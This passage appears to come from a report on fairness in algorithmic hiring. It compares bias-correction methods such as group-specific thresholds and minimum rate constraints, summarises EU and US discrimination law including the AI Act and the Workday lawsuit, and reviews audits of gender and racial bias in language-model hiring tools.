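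Anyone who equalises error rates between groups must also check the result on people whom the model hasn't seen. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) reports a review by Zietlow and colleagues of published methods for equalising error rates in image recognition. None had measured the rates on data separate from the training data. Large models can fit their training data without error, in which case every group's error rate is already zero and the requirement to equalise the rates has no effect. The methods had mostly narrowed the gap by making recognition worse for everyone.

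Constrained training is best when a company builds its own model and knows the protected trait of past applicants but does not want to ask new ones. The advantage of not asking may be smaller than it looks, because if the features reveal sex, training can meet the constraint by rewarding membership of the women's association, which indirectly favours women. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite work by Lohaus and colleagues in which several methods for achieving demographic parity made statistically indistinguishable decisions about individuals.

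### Setting thresholds for each group

A company that buys its scores from a vendor usually can't retrain the model, but it can choose the score needed for selection. By raising this threshold for group A and lowering it for group B, it could select 425 people from each group instead of 500 from A and 350 from B. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that, when scores are calibrated, adjusting the groups' thresholds loses the least accuracy for a given reduction in the gap.

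The effect depends on how many of the people near the threshold are capable. Suppose that, according to the work test, 45 of the 75 people in A who lose their places are capable, as are 38 of the 75 people in B who gain places. The table compares this with two other ways to reach demographic parity. If the company only raises A's threshold, 150 people lose their places, and we can suppose that 105 of them are capable. If it only lowers B's threshold, 150 people gain places, of whom 60 are capable.

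| | Original | Move 75 places from A to B | Only cut A | Only raise B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected (A / B) | 500 / 350 | 425 / 425 | 350 / 350 | 500 / 500 |
| Capable people rejected (A / B) | 100 / 130 | 145 / 92 | 205 / 130 | 100 / 70 |
| False negative rate (A / B) | 20% / 37% | 29% / 26% | 41% / 37% | 20% / 20% |
| Classified correctly | 77.0% | 76.3% | 74.0% | 75.5% |

Moving 75 places brings the gap between the false negative rates within the panel's 5-point limit and lowers accuracy by less than 1 point. The loss would look larger if accuracy were measured against the managers' records. If only 30 of the 75 people added from B were recorded as qualified, accuracy would appear to fall from 80% to 78.5%, because some good decisions would be counted as mistakes.

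Separate thresholds for each group leave the order of candidates within a group unchanged. They therefore work well when a vendor's scores rank people correctly within each group but are too low for everyone in B. They work poorly when the scores barely distinguish B's capable applicants from the rest. They also require the company to know each applicant's group when it decides, and to treat people with the same score differently because of their group. The next section covers whether the law permits this.

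### Levelling down and minimum standards

Cutting A to 350 places satisfies demographic parity and the panel's limit on false negative rates, but it helps nobody in B and rejects another 105 capable people in A. This is an example of levelling down, which Mittelstadt and colleagues define as making a better-off group worse off when this isn't needed to help anybody else. Moving 75 places from A to B isn't levelling down if the company has only 850 places, because B's applicants can gain places only if A's lose them.

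The problem is most serious when helping one group doesn't require taking anything from another. Suppose a model misses 30% of future lung cancers in Black patients and 20% in white patients. A hospital lowers the risk threshold for scanning Black patients until it misses 25%, and decides that going further would cause too many needless scans. It could close the remaining gap by raising the threshold for white patients until it misses 25% of their cancers. This would miss 50 more cases among every 1,000 white patients who will develop the disease, without benefiting any Black patient.

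Software can automatically equalize two groups' rates by raising one and lowering the other, though no sensible doctor would do this deliberately. Demographic parity requires equal rates without specifying what the rate should be, so developers usually pick the most accurate model that satisfies it. Accuracy falls least when the decisions changed are those the model is least certain about. Both groups contain such cases, so the chosen model often changes decisions in both.

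Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, on a standard dataset, with slightly more complex decision trees than its instructions use. For each of the three fairness measures they tried, the toolkit improved the result for one sex and worsened it for the other. Reweighting German credit data with IBM's toolkit, AI Fairness 360, also worsened the result for men. Developers can easily overlook such losses because they tend to report only the gap between groups. Reporting both groups' rates before and after the change, as in the table above, would reveal them.

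Levelling down, which achieves equality by taking things away, has a long history outside computing. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them. Black residents gained no pool, and the city showed them that it would rather have no pools than share them. But levelling down isn't always wrong. Some colleges spend so much on men's sport that they could never afford to do the same for women, and equality then requires spending less on men. In Oregon, Benton County temporarily stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone, in support of same-sex couples, who were not allowed to marry. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly hold back a model's performance for a favoured group to press the company to improve it for everyone. Such cases need a specific justification, and a toolkit that only minimises a gap doesn't supply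 one.

Their alternative is a minimum rate constraint, which sets a minimum selection rate for each group. The hiring panel might require the algorithm to select at least 75% of the capable people in A and in B. The original algorithm fails because it selects only 63% of those in B. Moving 75 places from A to B also fails, because it gives 71% in A and 74% in B. Selecting fewer people from A without selecting more from B fails too, with 59% in A and 63% in B. Raising B's rate alone passes, with 80% in each group. Lowering a group's rate never helps that group meet its minimum, so the company has no reason to do it unless another group needs the places.

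In their demonstration, they adjusted a separate threshold for each sex. Women's selection rate rose until it matched men's, and then both rose together. They also tried raising women's rate only as far as ordinary demographic parity would have raised it, while leaving men's unchanged. This kept more accuracy than parity did but left a gap between the two rates. These results came from the same data used to set the thresholds, so they show how the method works more than how well it would do on new applicants.

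The main objection to levelling up is that it usually loses more accuracy than ordinary methods for the same degree of equality, as Mittelstadt and colleagues accept. In the table, 90 of the 150 people added from B can't do the job. A hospital can pay for more scans to deal with extra false alarms, as they recommend, but an employer can't easily pay 90 unsuitable staff.

A minimum standard is harder to meet when places are limited. On the figures above, selecting 75% of the capable people in both groups would take about 900 places. If the company has exactly 850, no pair of thresholds will achieve this. The company would have to create more places, improve the algorithm or accept a lower minimum, and the standard doesn't determine which it should do.

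Minimums also permit large gaps. An algorithm that selected 99% of capable people in A and 75% in B would pass, although a capable person in B could complain that the company was 25 times as likely to miss her as a capable person in A. People who think equality matters in itself, or who worry about patterns that follow race or sex, have reason to want a limit on the gap too. The panel must also set the minimum for a rate that people want to be higher. The share of applicants who get loans may not qualify, because more loans can mean more bankruptcies. A court should set its minimum for the share of harmless defendants it releases, not for the share of defendants it labels dangerous.

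### What comparisons of the methods have found

Toolkits make it easy to try several methods, but the methods don't always improve fairness. Mittelstadt and colleagues found that some of the code samples in AI Fairness 360 failed to improve fairness even on their training data. Any comparison therefore needs an uncorrected model as a baseline. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) includes such a baseline in its comparison of eight methods, some of which combine several models or stages.

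Accuracy is also a poor guide to a method's effects. In Ionescu and colleagues' simulations, six kinds of model, from simple regression to neural networks, all kept their overall accuracy while missing more cases in the group with the higher base rate. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) cites research on image recognition in which methods improved fairness by worsening performance for all groups.

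It also cites evidence that correcting for one protected trait can increase bias on another. Suppose A is men and B is women, and ethnic minority applicants received 150 of the men's 500 places and 105 of the women's 350, or 30% of the total. The company then moves 75 places from men to women. If 45 of the men who lose places belong to ethnic minorities but only 15 of the women who gain them do, the number of places held by minority applicants falls from 255 to 225, or 26% of the total. If the company compared only men and women, it would see only the improvement. It should compare results before and after each change for every protected trait it can measure, and for combinations such as minority women.

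The most promising first step for the hiring company is to spend money on labels. It can give the work test to a larger sample of past applicants, including people it rejected, and retrain the model on the results. If the false negative rates still differ by more than 5 points, it can add the constraint to the training, along with a minimum of 75% for each group. It should use separate thresholds only if a gap remains and the law allows them. If the trained model meets the limit by rejecting more of the capable people in A while B's false negative rate stays at 37%, the panel should send it back.

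## Checking what the law requires and forbids

The hiring company planned to set separate thresholds for each group only if the law allows them. Suppose that group A is men, group B is women, and the algorithm selects 50% of the men and 35% of the women. In both the European Union and the United States, the company may have to justify that gap even though nobody intended it. The quickest way to close the gap is to lower the threshold for women. But the company could then reject a man whose score would have been high enough for a woman, which looks like direct discrimination. One legal rule can therefore require a company to remove a disparity while another forbids it to use the protected trait to do so.

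In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of its promotion exam because it feared a disparate impact suit over the racial gap in scores. Firefighters who had expected promotion then sued for disparate treatment. They won because the department lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost a disparate impact suit. But the Supreme Court accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. A designer therefore has more freedom before an algorithm scores anyone than afterward.

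### The European test for indirect discrimination

Under EU directives, a neutral rule that puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage is justified only if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving it.

A rejected woman would first need facts from which a court could presume discrimination. The gap in selection rates might be enough, though EU law sets no fixed ratio. Applicants rarely have such figures, and the EU's Court of Justice has partly allowed for this. In *Danfoss* (1989), it held that if a pay system is completely opaque and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), it held that a rejected applicant has no right to see the employer's hiring information, but that courts may count it against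 the employer if it refuses to disclose any. A company that can't explain its algorithm therefore starts such a case at a disadvantage.

The burden of proof then moves to the company. Finding capable staff is a legitimate aim. The company needs evidence that the algorithm identifies capable people to show that it is an appropriate means. Showing that it is necessary is harder, because the work test showed that the algorithm misses a larger share of capable women than of capable men. If retraining on work test results would find more capable women at a reasonable cost, the company will struggle to argue that it needs the current version. The company would have a better case if the gap came from a certificate that the job really requires.

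EU law lets employers treat people differently because of sex or ethnic origin only in narrow exceptions, such as genuine requirements of the job. It is more flexible about age, where a legitimate aim can sometimes justify direct differences in treatment.

### Formal and substantive equality

Formal equality means applying the same rules to everyone regardless of their traits. Substantive equality also takes account of existing disadvantages, so that people have a real chance of benefiting from those rules. Wachter and colleagues argue that the fundamental aim of EU non-discrimination law is substantive equality, and that the law is meant to change society as well as stop new discrimination.

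They conclude that bias-preserving measures, which an algorithm always passes if it copies the labels perfectly, carry extra legal risk because any gap they allow between groups can create a presumption of discrimination. The hiring algorithm has equal error rates when judged against the managers' records, but a claimant could point to the difference in selection rates, and the company would have to justify it.

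*D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007) concerned tests used to place Roma children in special schools. Roma children made up 50–90% of the pupils there but only about 2% of the population, and the European Court of Human Rights found discrimination. The ruling supports considering outcomes, although the court is not an EU institution.

The Court of Justice has been less consistent about the aim. EU directives allow, but do not generally require, governments to adopt positive action, meaning measures that compensate for a group's disadvantages. In *Kalanke* (1995), the court rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred equally qualified women where women were underrepresented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule because employers could still consider reasons specific to a male candidate. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could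 favour a less qualified candidate. These rulings are hard to explain if substantive equality always comes first. They suggest a compromise in which unequal outcomes can reveal a problem, but the law strictly limits the use of preferences to correct it.

Wachter and colleagues' practical warning holds even if they overstate how clear the law's aim is, because the definition of indirect discrimination requires a disparity to be justified. But a bias-transforming measure can also be unlawful. If the company reached demographic parity by lowering the threshold for women, it would give them an automatic preference, much like the rule the Court of Justice rejected in *Kalanke*.

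### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems as high-risk if they sort job applications, assess people's credit or decide on public benefits. Article 10 requires developers of such systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. The hiring company would therefore have to explain why a manager's past judgement is an acceptable label for ability.

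The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The article does not name a fairness measure or set a maximum gap, so following it will not settle whether the company should have chosen equal opportunity or demographic parity.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Non-discrimination law already applies to all these systems.

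Testing for bias requires knowing people's protected traits, and EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on that list, so the company can record them under the ordinary data protection rules. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment replaced that provision with Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and providers and users of other AI. Article 4a already applies, so that developers can prepare for the duties that take effect later.

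The permission applies only when using the data is strictly necessary, so an organisation cannot rely on it if synthetic or anonymised data would work. The organisation must restrict access to the data, pseudonymise them, record why it needed them and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection bodies asked in January 2026 for the strict necessity test to remain. Legislators kept it.

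These conditions limit the earlier advice to keep protected traits in a separate file. If the file records ethnicity, the company may have to delete that data and ask people for it again before testing a later version of the algorithm. Other parties are also not allowed to access the data, which makes outside audits harder. An auditor could instead send test code to the company and receive only the totals.

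The amended Act may also help with the problem of evidence. It lets public bodies that enforce equality law obtain documents about an AI system through the market surveillance authority, which can request them from the provider. An equality body could use these documents to investigate a system that no individual applicant could examine.

### The American tests and the four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban covers disparate treatment, and the Supreme Court extended it to disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disadvantaged Black workers.

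Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The claimant must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

For the first step, employers often use the four-fifths rule from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The rule divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and generally treats a result below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. For the 2,000 applicants, this gives

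(350/1,000) / (500/1,000) = 0.35/0.50 = 0.70.

The algorithm therefore fails. The company could pass without adding places by moving 28 from men to women, since 378/472 is just over 0.80. But if those 28 changes affect capable people in the same proportions as the 75 in the previous section, the false negative rates would be about 23% for men and 33% for women, which still misses the panel's limit by a wide margin.

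The improved algorithm described earlier, which has equal error rates on the work test, selects 500 men and 410 women, a ratio of 0.82. It therefore meets both standards without a separate threshold for women.

The four-fifths rule is only a rough guide. Selection rates of 95% and 80% differ by 15 points, but their ratio is 0.84, which is above the 0.8 threshold. If a company picks five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but picking one more woman would raise it to 0.8, which passes. Courts therefore also consider whether a gap could be due to chance. With 1,000 applicants in each group, a 15-point gap is almost certainly not due to chance.

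Since 1991, Title VII has also forbidden employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The hiring algorithm would probably count as such a test, which would make separate thresholds unlawful as a remedy even when they make selection more accurate.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which bans discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel went further in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), written for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. It concludes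 that the commission's approach to disparate impact is unconstitutional.

The memo's main argument is that employers who fear liability for statistical gaps will make decisions by race to avoid it. On this view, disparate impact is acceptable only as a way to uncover likely intentional discrimination. The office sets out three limits:

- An employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and high school graduation requirements count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise.
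- The claimant must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- The claimant must prove that an alternative would cause less disparity and work equally well, including in cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

The hiring company would probably do better under these limits than in Europe. Its algorithm is plausibly connected to the job, and the company could argue that retraining is a worse alternative because the work test is expensive.

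The office can point to *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case in which the Supreme Court warned that liability based on statistics alone could push organisations towards quotas. It also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), which narrowed the Voting Rights Act in a similar way. The memo is weakest on *Griggs*. It presumes that the kind of diploma requirement the court rejected in that case is job-related, and it suggests that Duke Power, the employer, posed a serious risk of intentional discrimination. The company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect, but the Supreme Court ruled against it even though lower courts had found no discriminatory intent.

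Under the memo, an employer could also face criticism both for ignoring an equally effective algorithm with less disparity and for looking for one. Refusing such an alternative can be a sign of intentional discrimination, but the Office of Legal Counsel also regards a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. The safest reason to change the hiring algorithm is that the new version finds more capable people, which would be a good reason even if nobody knew the applicants' race or sex.

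According to Zheliabovskii's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026), the memo guides federal agencies but does not change Title VII or stop applicants from suing. The memo also does not address age discrimination, for which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims since 2005. Even so, Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that it complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. Stopping would be a poor response because the company could still lose a private suit over a gap it had chosen not to measure.

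The EEOC has been withdrawing its older guidance as well. It rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action on 6 July 2026, according to Ogletree. *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reports that the commission voted in October to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records. It plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, next. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. National Law Review notes that the change would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines, and employers could still calculate the four-fifths ratio without them.

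Ending the collection of workforce data may have a more lasting effect. In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing the reports in which employers give their workers' race and sex. In December, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026) reported that the commission had voted 2–1 to abolish them. The commission had used the reports for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. Without them, more of the evidence will have to come from employers' own tests and from lawsuits.

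### Federal purchases and state rules

A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, applies to large language models that federal agencies buy. It requires the models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology that distorts their output. Vendors may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for or can readily see those judgements.

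The order does not regulate private employers, and a formula that scores job applications is not a large language model. But a vendor that sells agencies a screening tool built on a large language model would be wise to document that its corrections for bias make the tool more accurate, rather than describing them only as a way to achieve equal outcomes.

Some states have moved in the other direction. Regulations from California's Civil Rights Council, in force since 1 October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, and courts can consider whether an employer tested for bias and how well. That gives the hiring company a legal reason to save the panel's decisions and the work test results. From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations will also require many businesses that use automated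 technology for significant decisions to notify people and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, requiring developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026. A December 2025 executive order criticised the law and directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. Given this pressure to change the law, a company hiring in Colorado should check which duties currently apply instead of relying on summaries of the 2024 version. Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

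### Whether the vendor is liable: Mobley v. Workday

Many employers buy their algorithms, so a rejected applicant may not know whether to blame the employer or the vendor. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that its screening tools blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). The plaintiffs also allege discrimination against women.

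Workday replies that employers make the hiring decisions, but in 2024 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent when they delegated screening to its software. She did not decide whether the software discriminates, but her ruling means a vendor can't assume that only its customers are liable.

In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants to pursue the age claim together. On 22 June 2026, she largely rejected Workday's attempt to dismiss later additions to the suit. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she ruled that California's anti-discrimination law can cover people outside the state applying for jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim about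 Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure.

She also allowed a claim that the software uses employment gaps as a proxy for disability. Workday says that it tests its products rigorously and that its technology considers only qualifications, not protected traits. Software that doesn't consider disability directly could still use a proxy for it. Workday could test for this by scoring pairs of applications that differ only in an employment gap, as the hiring panel planned to do for parental leave.

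The current dispute is about whether the applicants can sue as a group. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims and asked Lin to break up the group suing over age, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that the case involves three features built by two companies and trained on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined. According to Mills, the hearing on the age group is on 9 March 2027.

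Workday's argument matters because disparate impact claims usually depend on a particular practice. If every employer's settings create a different practice, each applicant may need a separate case, which few could afford. But if a common component lowers older people's scores at every employer, separate cases could hide the pattern. The hiring company should ask its vendor for the test results and a record of the settings for each version, so it can tell which component caused a gap.

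### What each legal system allows

The table applies to hiring decisions and to differences by sex or race. Where it says "doubts", a court could plausibly rule either way.

| Intervention | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on a better label | Permits | Permits |
| Remove a proxy that has no value for the job | Permits | Permits, though the Justice Department objects if the purpose is racial balance |
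| Record protected traits to test for bias | Permits for sex; permits for ethnicity if strictly necessary and with safeguards | Permits |
| Reweight the records or add a fairness constraint before release | Doubts: more likely lawful if it corrects errors in the labels | Doubts: *Ricci* leaves room for fair design, but the Justice Department objects to balancing by race |
| Prefer the underrepresented group when candidates are equally qualified | Permits where national law does and each candidate's circumstances count; forbids if automatic | Doubts: older Supreme Court cases allowed limited plans, but the Justice Department questions them |
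| Set separate thresholds for each group | Doubts at best: forbids automatic preferences outside the limits of positive action | Forbids for employment tests |
| Keep the gap | Permits if the algorithm is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim | Permits if the algorithm is job-related, consistent with business necessity and no equally effective alternative has less impact |

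## Setting requirements for systems that read and write language

The hiring algorithm in the earlier sections scored a few facts from an application form. Many employers now use software that reads whole CVs, and people reveal a lot about themselves in how they write. Such a system can treat men and women equally on average and still give lower scores to the women who write in a typically feminine way.

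### Penalising people by gender norms

Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021), in *Social Norm Bias*, measured this effect in 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They removed names, titles and pronouns, then trained models to predict each person's occupation from the remaining text. Recruiters can use such predictions to decide whom to approach, so a woman engineer whom the model misclassifies may never hear about a job.

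The researchers trained a second model to predict whether each biography had originally used "she" or "he", and used its estimated probability of "she" to score how closely the biography followed gender norms. They gave women and men equal weight within each occupation so that the model couldn't succeed just by learning which occupations have more women. Its predictions were correct 68% of the time, and the words it associated with each gender largely matched ratings by students at US universities.

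Next, they took only the women in each occupation and correlated this score with the probability that the first model gave to each woman's real occupation. In occupations dominated by men, the correlation tended to be negative, meaning that the model recognised a woman's occupation more easily if her writing was less feminine. Finally, they correlated these correlations with the share of women in each occupation. A value of 0 would mean that the two were unrelated, and 1 that the correlation rose steadily with the share of women. The table gives this figure for one family of models after four of the corrections described earlier.

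| Correction | Typical gap between women and men in the share recognised | Correlation with gender norms |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | 0 points | 0.85 |
| Reweighting | 6.1 points | 0.77 |
| Fairness constraint during training | 3.5 points | 0.59 |
| Training against a second model that predicts sex | 15 points | 0.55 |

Separate thresholds closed the gap between women and men but left the effect of gender norms unchanged, because they don't change the order of people within a group. Suppose the hiring company lowers the threshold for women until it rejects 20 of every 100 capable women, the same as for men. If 17 of those 20 are among the 50 women with the more feminine CVs, the false negative rate is 34% in that half and 6% in the other, a difference the panel would miss if it compared only women with men.

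Some gendered words are also fair evidence of occupation. "Computer" is slightly masculine in these biographies, but it helps identify software engineers. When Cheng and colleagues scored gender norms using only words irrelevant to the occupation, the correlation under separate thresholds fell from 0.85 to 0.60. For BERT, an early language model, it fell from 0.46 to about zero. Much of the apparent penalty in that model may therefore have come from relevant information.

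Later studies have found that style affects larger models too. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), as described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, found that language models made racist associations from African American dialect, even when the text did not mention race. Training the models on human feedback hid this prejudice instead of removing it. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked four language models to suggest salaries for applicants with identical work histories. Describing an applicant in stereotypically masculine terms, such as "decisive" instead of "empathetic", raised the suggested salary by 1.0–2.9% even when the name stayed the same. An employer might consider some of the wording relevant, such as "technical lead" instead of "people manager", but the applicant's experience had not changed.

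### What changes with a language model

A large language model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, and so absorbs norms from the people who wrote it. Developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers, which adds the norms of the raters and of the company that instructed them. An employer usually can't inspect the text or the ratings, whereas Delphi's developers at least knew which moral judgements had gone into their system.

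A language model also has no single label to audit. The hiring company could trace its old algorithm's errors to the managers' records. But a language model that answers "Should we interview this applicant?" is not predicting any particular column of past records, so the company can still compare its answers with the work test but can't trace an error to a bad label.

The prompt, the text that an organisation gives the model with each request, effectively becomes part of the decision rule. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) had the model Llama 3.1 choose between a man and a woman for each job. It chose the woman 41% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 11% when the prompt gave it a disagreeable personality, and over 95% when the prompt made it open to new experiences. Job adverts can have a similar effect. About 2% of the adverts in the study asked for a man or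 a woman, and the models largely complied. Two employers using the same model may therefore have very different selection procedures, which Workday also argues as part of its defence.

### What audits of hiring models have found

Most auditors use the method of the CV experiments described earlier. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied it to the largest range of models. The table compares its results with those of the two studies above.

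| Audit | Models and scale | What varied | Model's task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 14 models; 24,024 pairs of applications each for race, and 48,048 for sex on 13 of them | Name | Decide whether to offer a phone interview | A 2023 model favoured white and male names; newer ones showed no gap or favoured Black and female names |
| Keita and colleagues | 5 models; 2,484 CVs in 12 versions | Name, pronouns, memberships and descriptions | Estimate a salary | Men's estimates were 1.0–2.8% higher |
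| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | 6 models; 332,044 Indian job adverts | "Mr" or "Ms" | Choose one of two equally qualified people | Women received from 1.4% to 87.3% of the recommendations |

In the first audit, GPT-3.5 offered interviews to applicants with white names 2.1 percentage points more often than to those with Black names. A field experiment with 108 large US employers had found a gap of 1.6 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.9 points. Of the newer models, nine of 13 significantly favoured applicants with Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and ten of the 12 tested for differences by sex favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

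Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training reversed the direction of the bias. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5, so the contrast between generations depends heavily on it. The newer models' gaps are no more acceptable, even though they favour groups that employers have often disadvantaged. With a gap of 3 percentage points, 30 more applicants in every 1,000 get an interview in one group than in the other, with identical applications.

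Equal selection rates can also hide differences in the jobs people get. When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model to recommend women half the time, most models still recommended women for lower-paid jobs, with a typical advertised wage between 9% and 57% lower than in the jobs where they chose men. In one model, the wage was about 16% higher for women. Looking at race and sex separately can also hide differences. Keita and colleagues cite a study of about 361,000 CVs in which a GPT model gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men.

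### Why the audits disagree

The task explains part of the difference. If two people differ only in being "Mr" or "Ms", a model that must choose one has no relevant information to use, so even a slight preference can decide nearly every case. A model that judges each application separately can accept or reject both people. GPT-3.5 gave different answers to the two applicants in only 5.8% of the pairs that tested race. Testing separate judgments is better for estimating how many people a bias affects when the model screens applicants one at a time, while the forced choice is more relevant to an employer with hundreds of similar applicants and five interview places.

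Auditors also differ in what they change. Gao and colleagues changed only names, while Keita and colleagues' main comparison changed names and gendered descriptions together. In a follow-up with 300 CVs, Keita and colleagues tested the two separately. A man's name, title and pronouns raised the suggested salary by 1.2–1.5% in three of four models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter. In the fourth, GPT-4o-mini, the name had no significant effect, but masculine descriptions still raised the suggested salary.

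The wording of a job advert can also affect how a model scores candidates. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, gave six small models adverts with different wording. Words such as "competitive" and "decisive" were associated with lower recommendation scores for women, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-white candidates. The main test on sex also changed the job titles, for example from Patient Care Coordinator to Regional Director, so the type of job may explain some of the effect.

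These differences make it risky for an employer to rely on a published audit, even one of the model it plans to buy. An audit that tests a model on American office jobs may reveal little about how the same model treats Indian construction workers.

### When identical treatment is the mistake

In 2024, Google's Gemini generated pictures of racially diverse Nazis. It also depicted America's Founding Fathers as a Native American man, a Black man and an Asian man, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Fairness Through Difference Awareness*. Showing a range of people is a sensible response to a request for "a doctor", but the appearance of particular historical figures is a matter of fact.

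In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) see the episode as a symptom of a wider problem. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 counted any difference between groups as a fault. Their own test has eight tasks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them the same in the other half.

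Four tasks concern facts, including law. One question describes a shop that bans headwear and asks which item the shop could refuse to let an applicant wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The correct answer is the baseball cap, because US employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice. The other four concern values. One question is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans, white Americans or neither as management analysts.

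Write A for the number of questions, out of the 1,000 that call for a distinction, in which the model picks the right group. Write W for the number, out of the other 1,000, in which it picks a group when it should treat both the same. The two scores are

difference awareness = A/1,000
contextual awareness = A/(A + W).

A model with A = 600 and W = 300 would score 60% and 67%. Guessing gives about 33% on both measures. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 95% on popular fairness tests but rarely above 75% on these measures. More capable models scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness.

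Instructing models to avoid bias made their difference awareness worse in nearly every case, even on factual questions. A model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was after being told to avoid bias.

The tasks about values need more caution. Someone who thinks employers should always ignore race would answer "neither" to every question about recruitment efforts and score zero for difference awareness. A low score on recruitment may therefore only mean that a model follows a different view of equality, whereas a low score on the legal task means that it gets the law wrong. Wang and colleagues accept that users may hold other values, and advise choosing relevant tasks instead of averaging all eight. A vendor selling to US federal agencies also has to consider the 2025 order on ideological neutrality.

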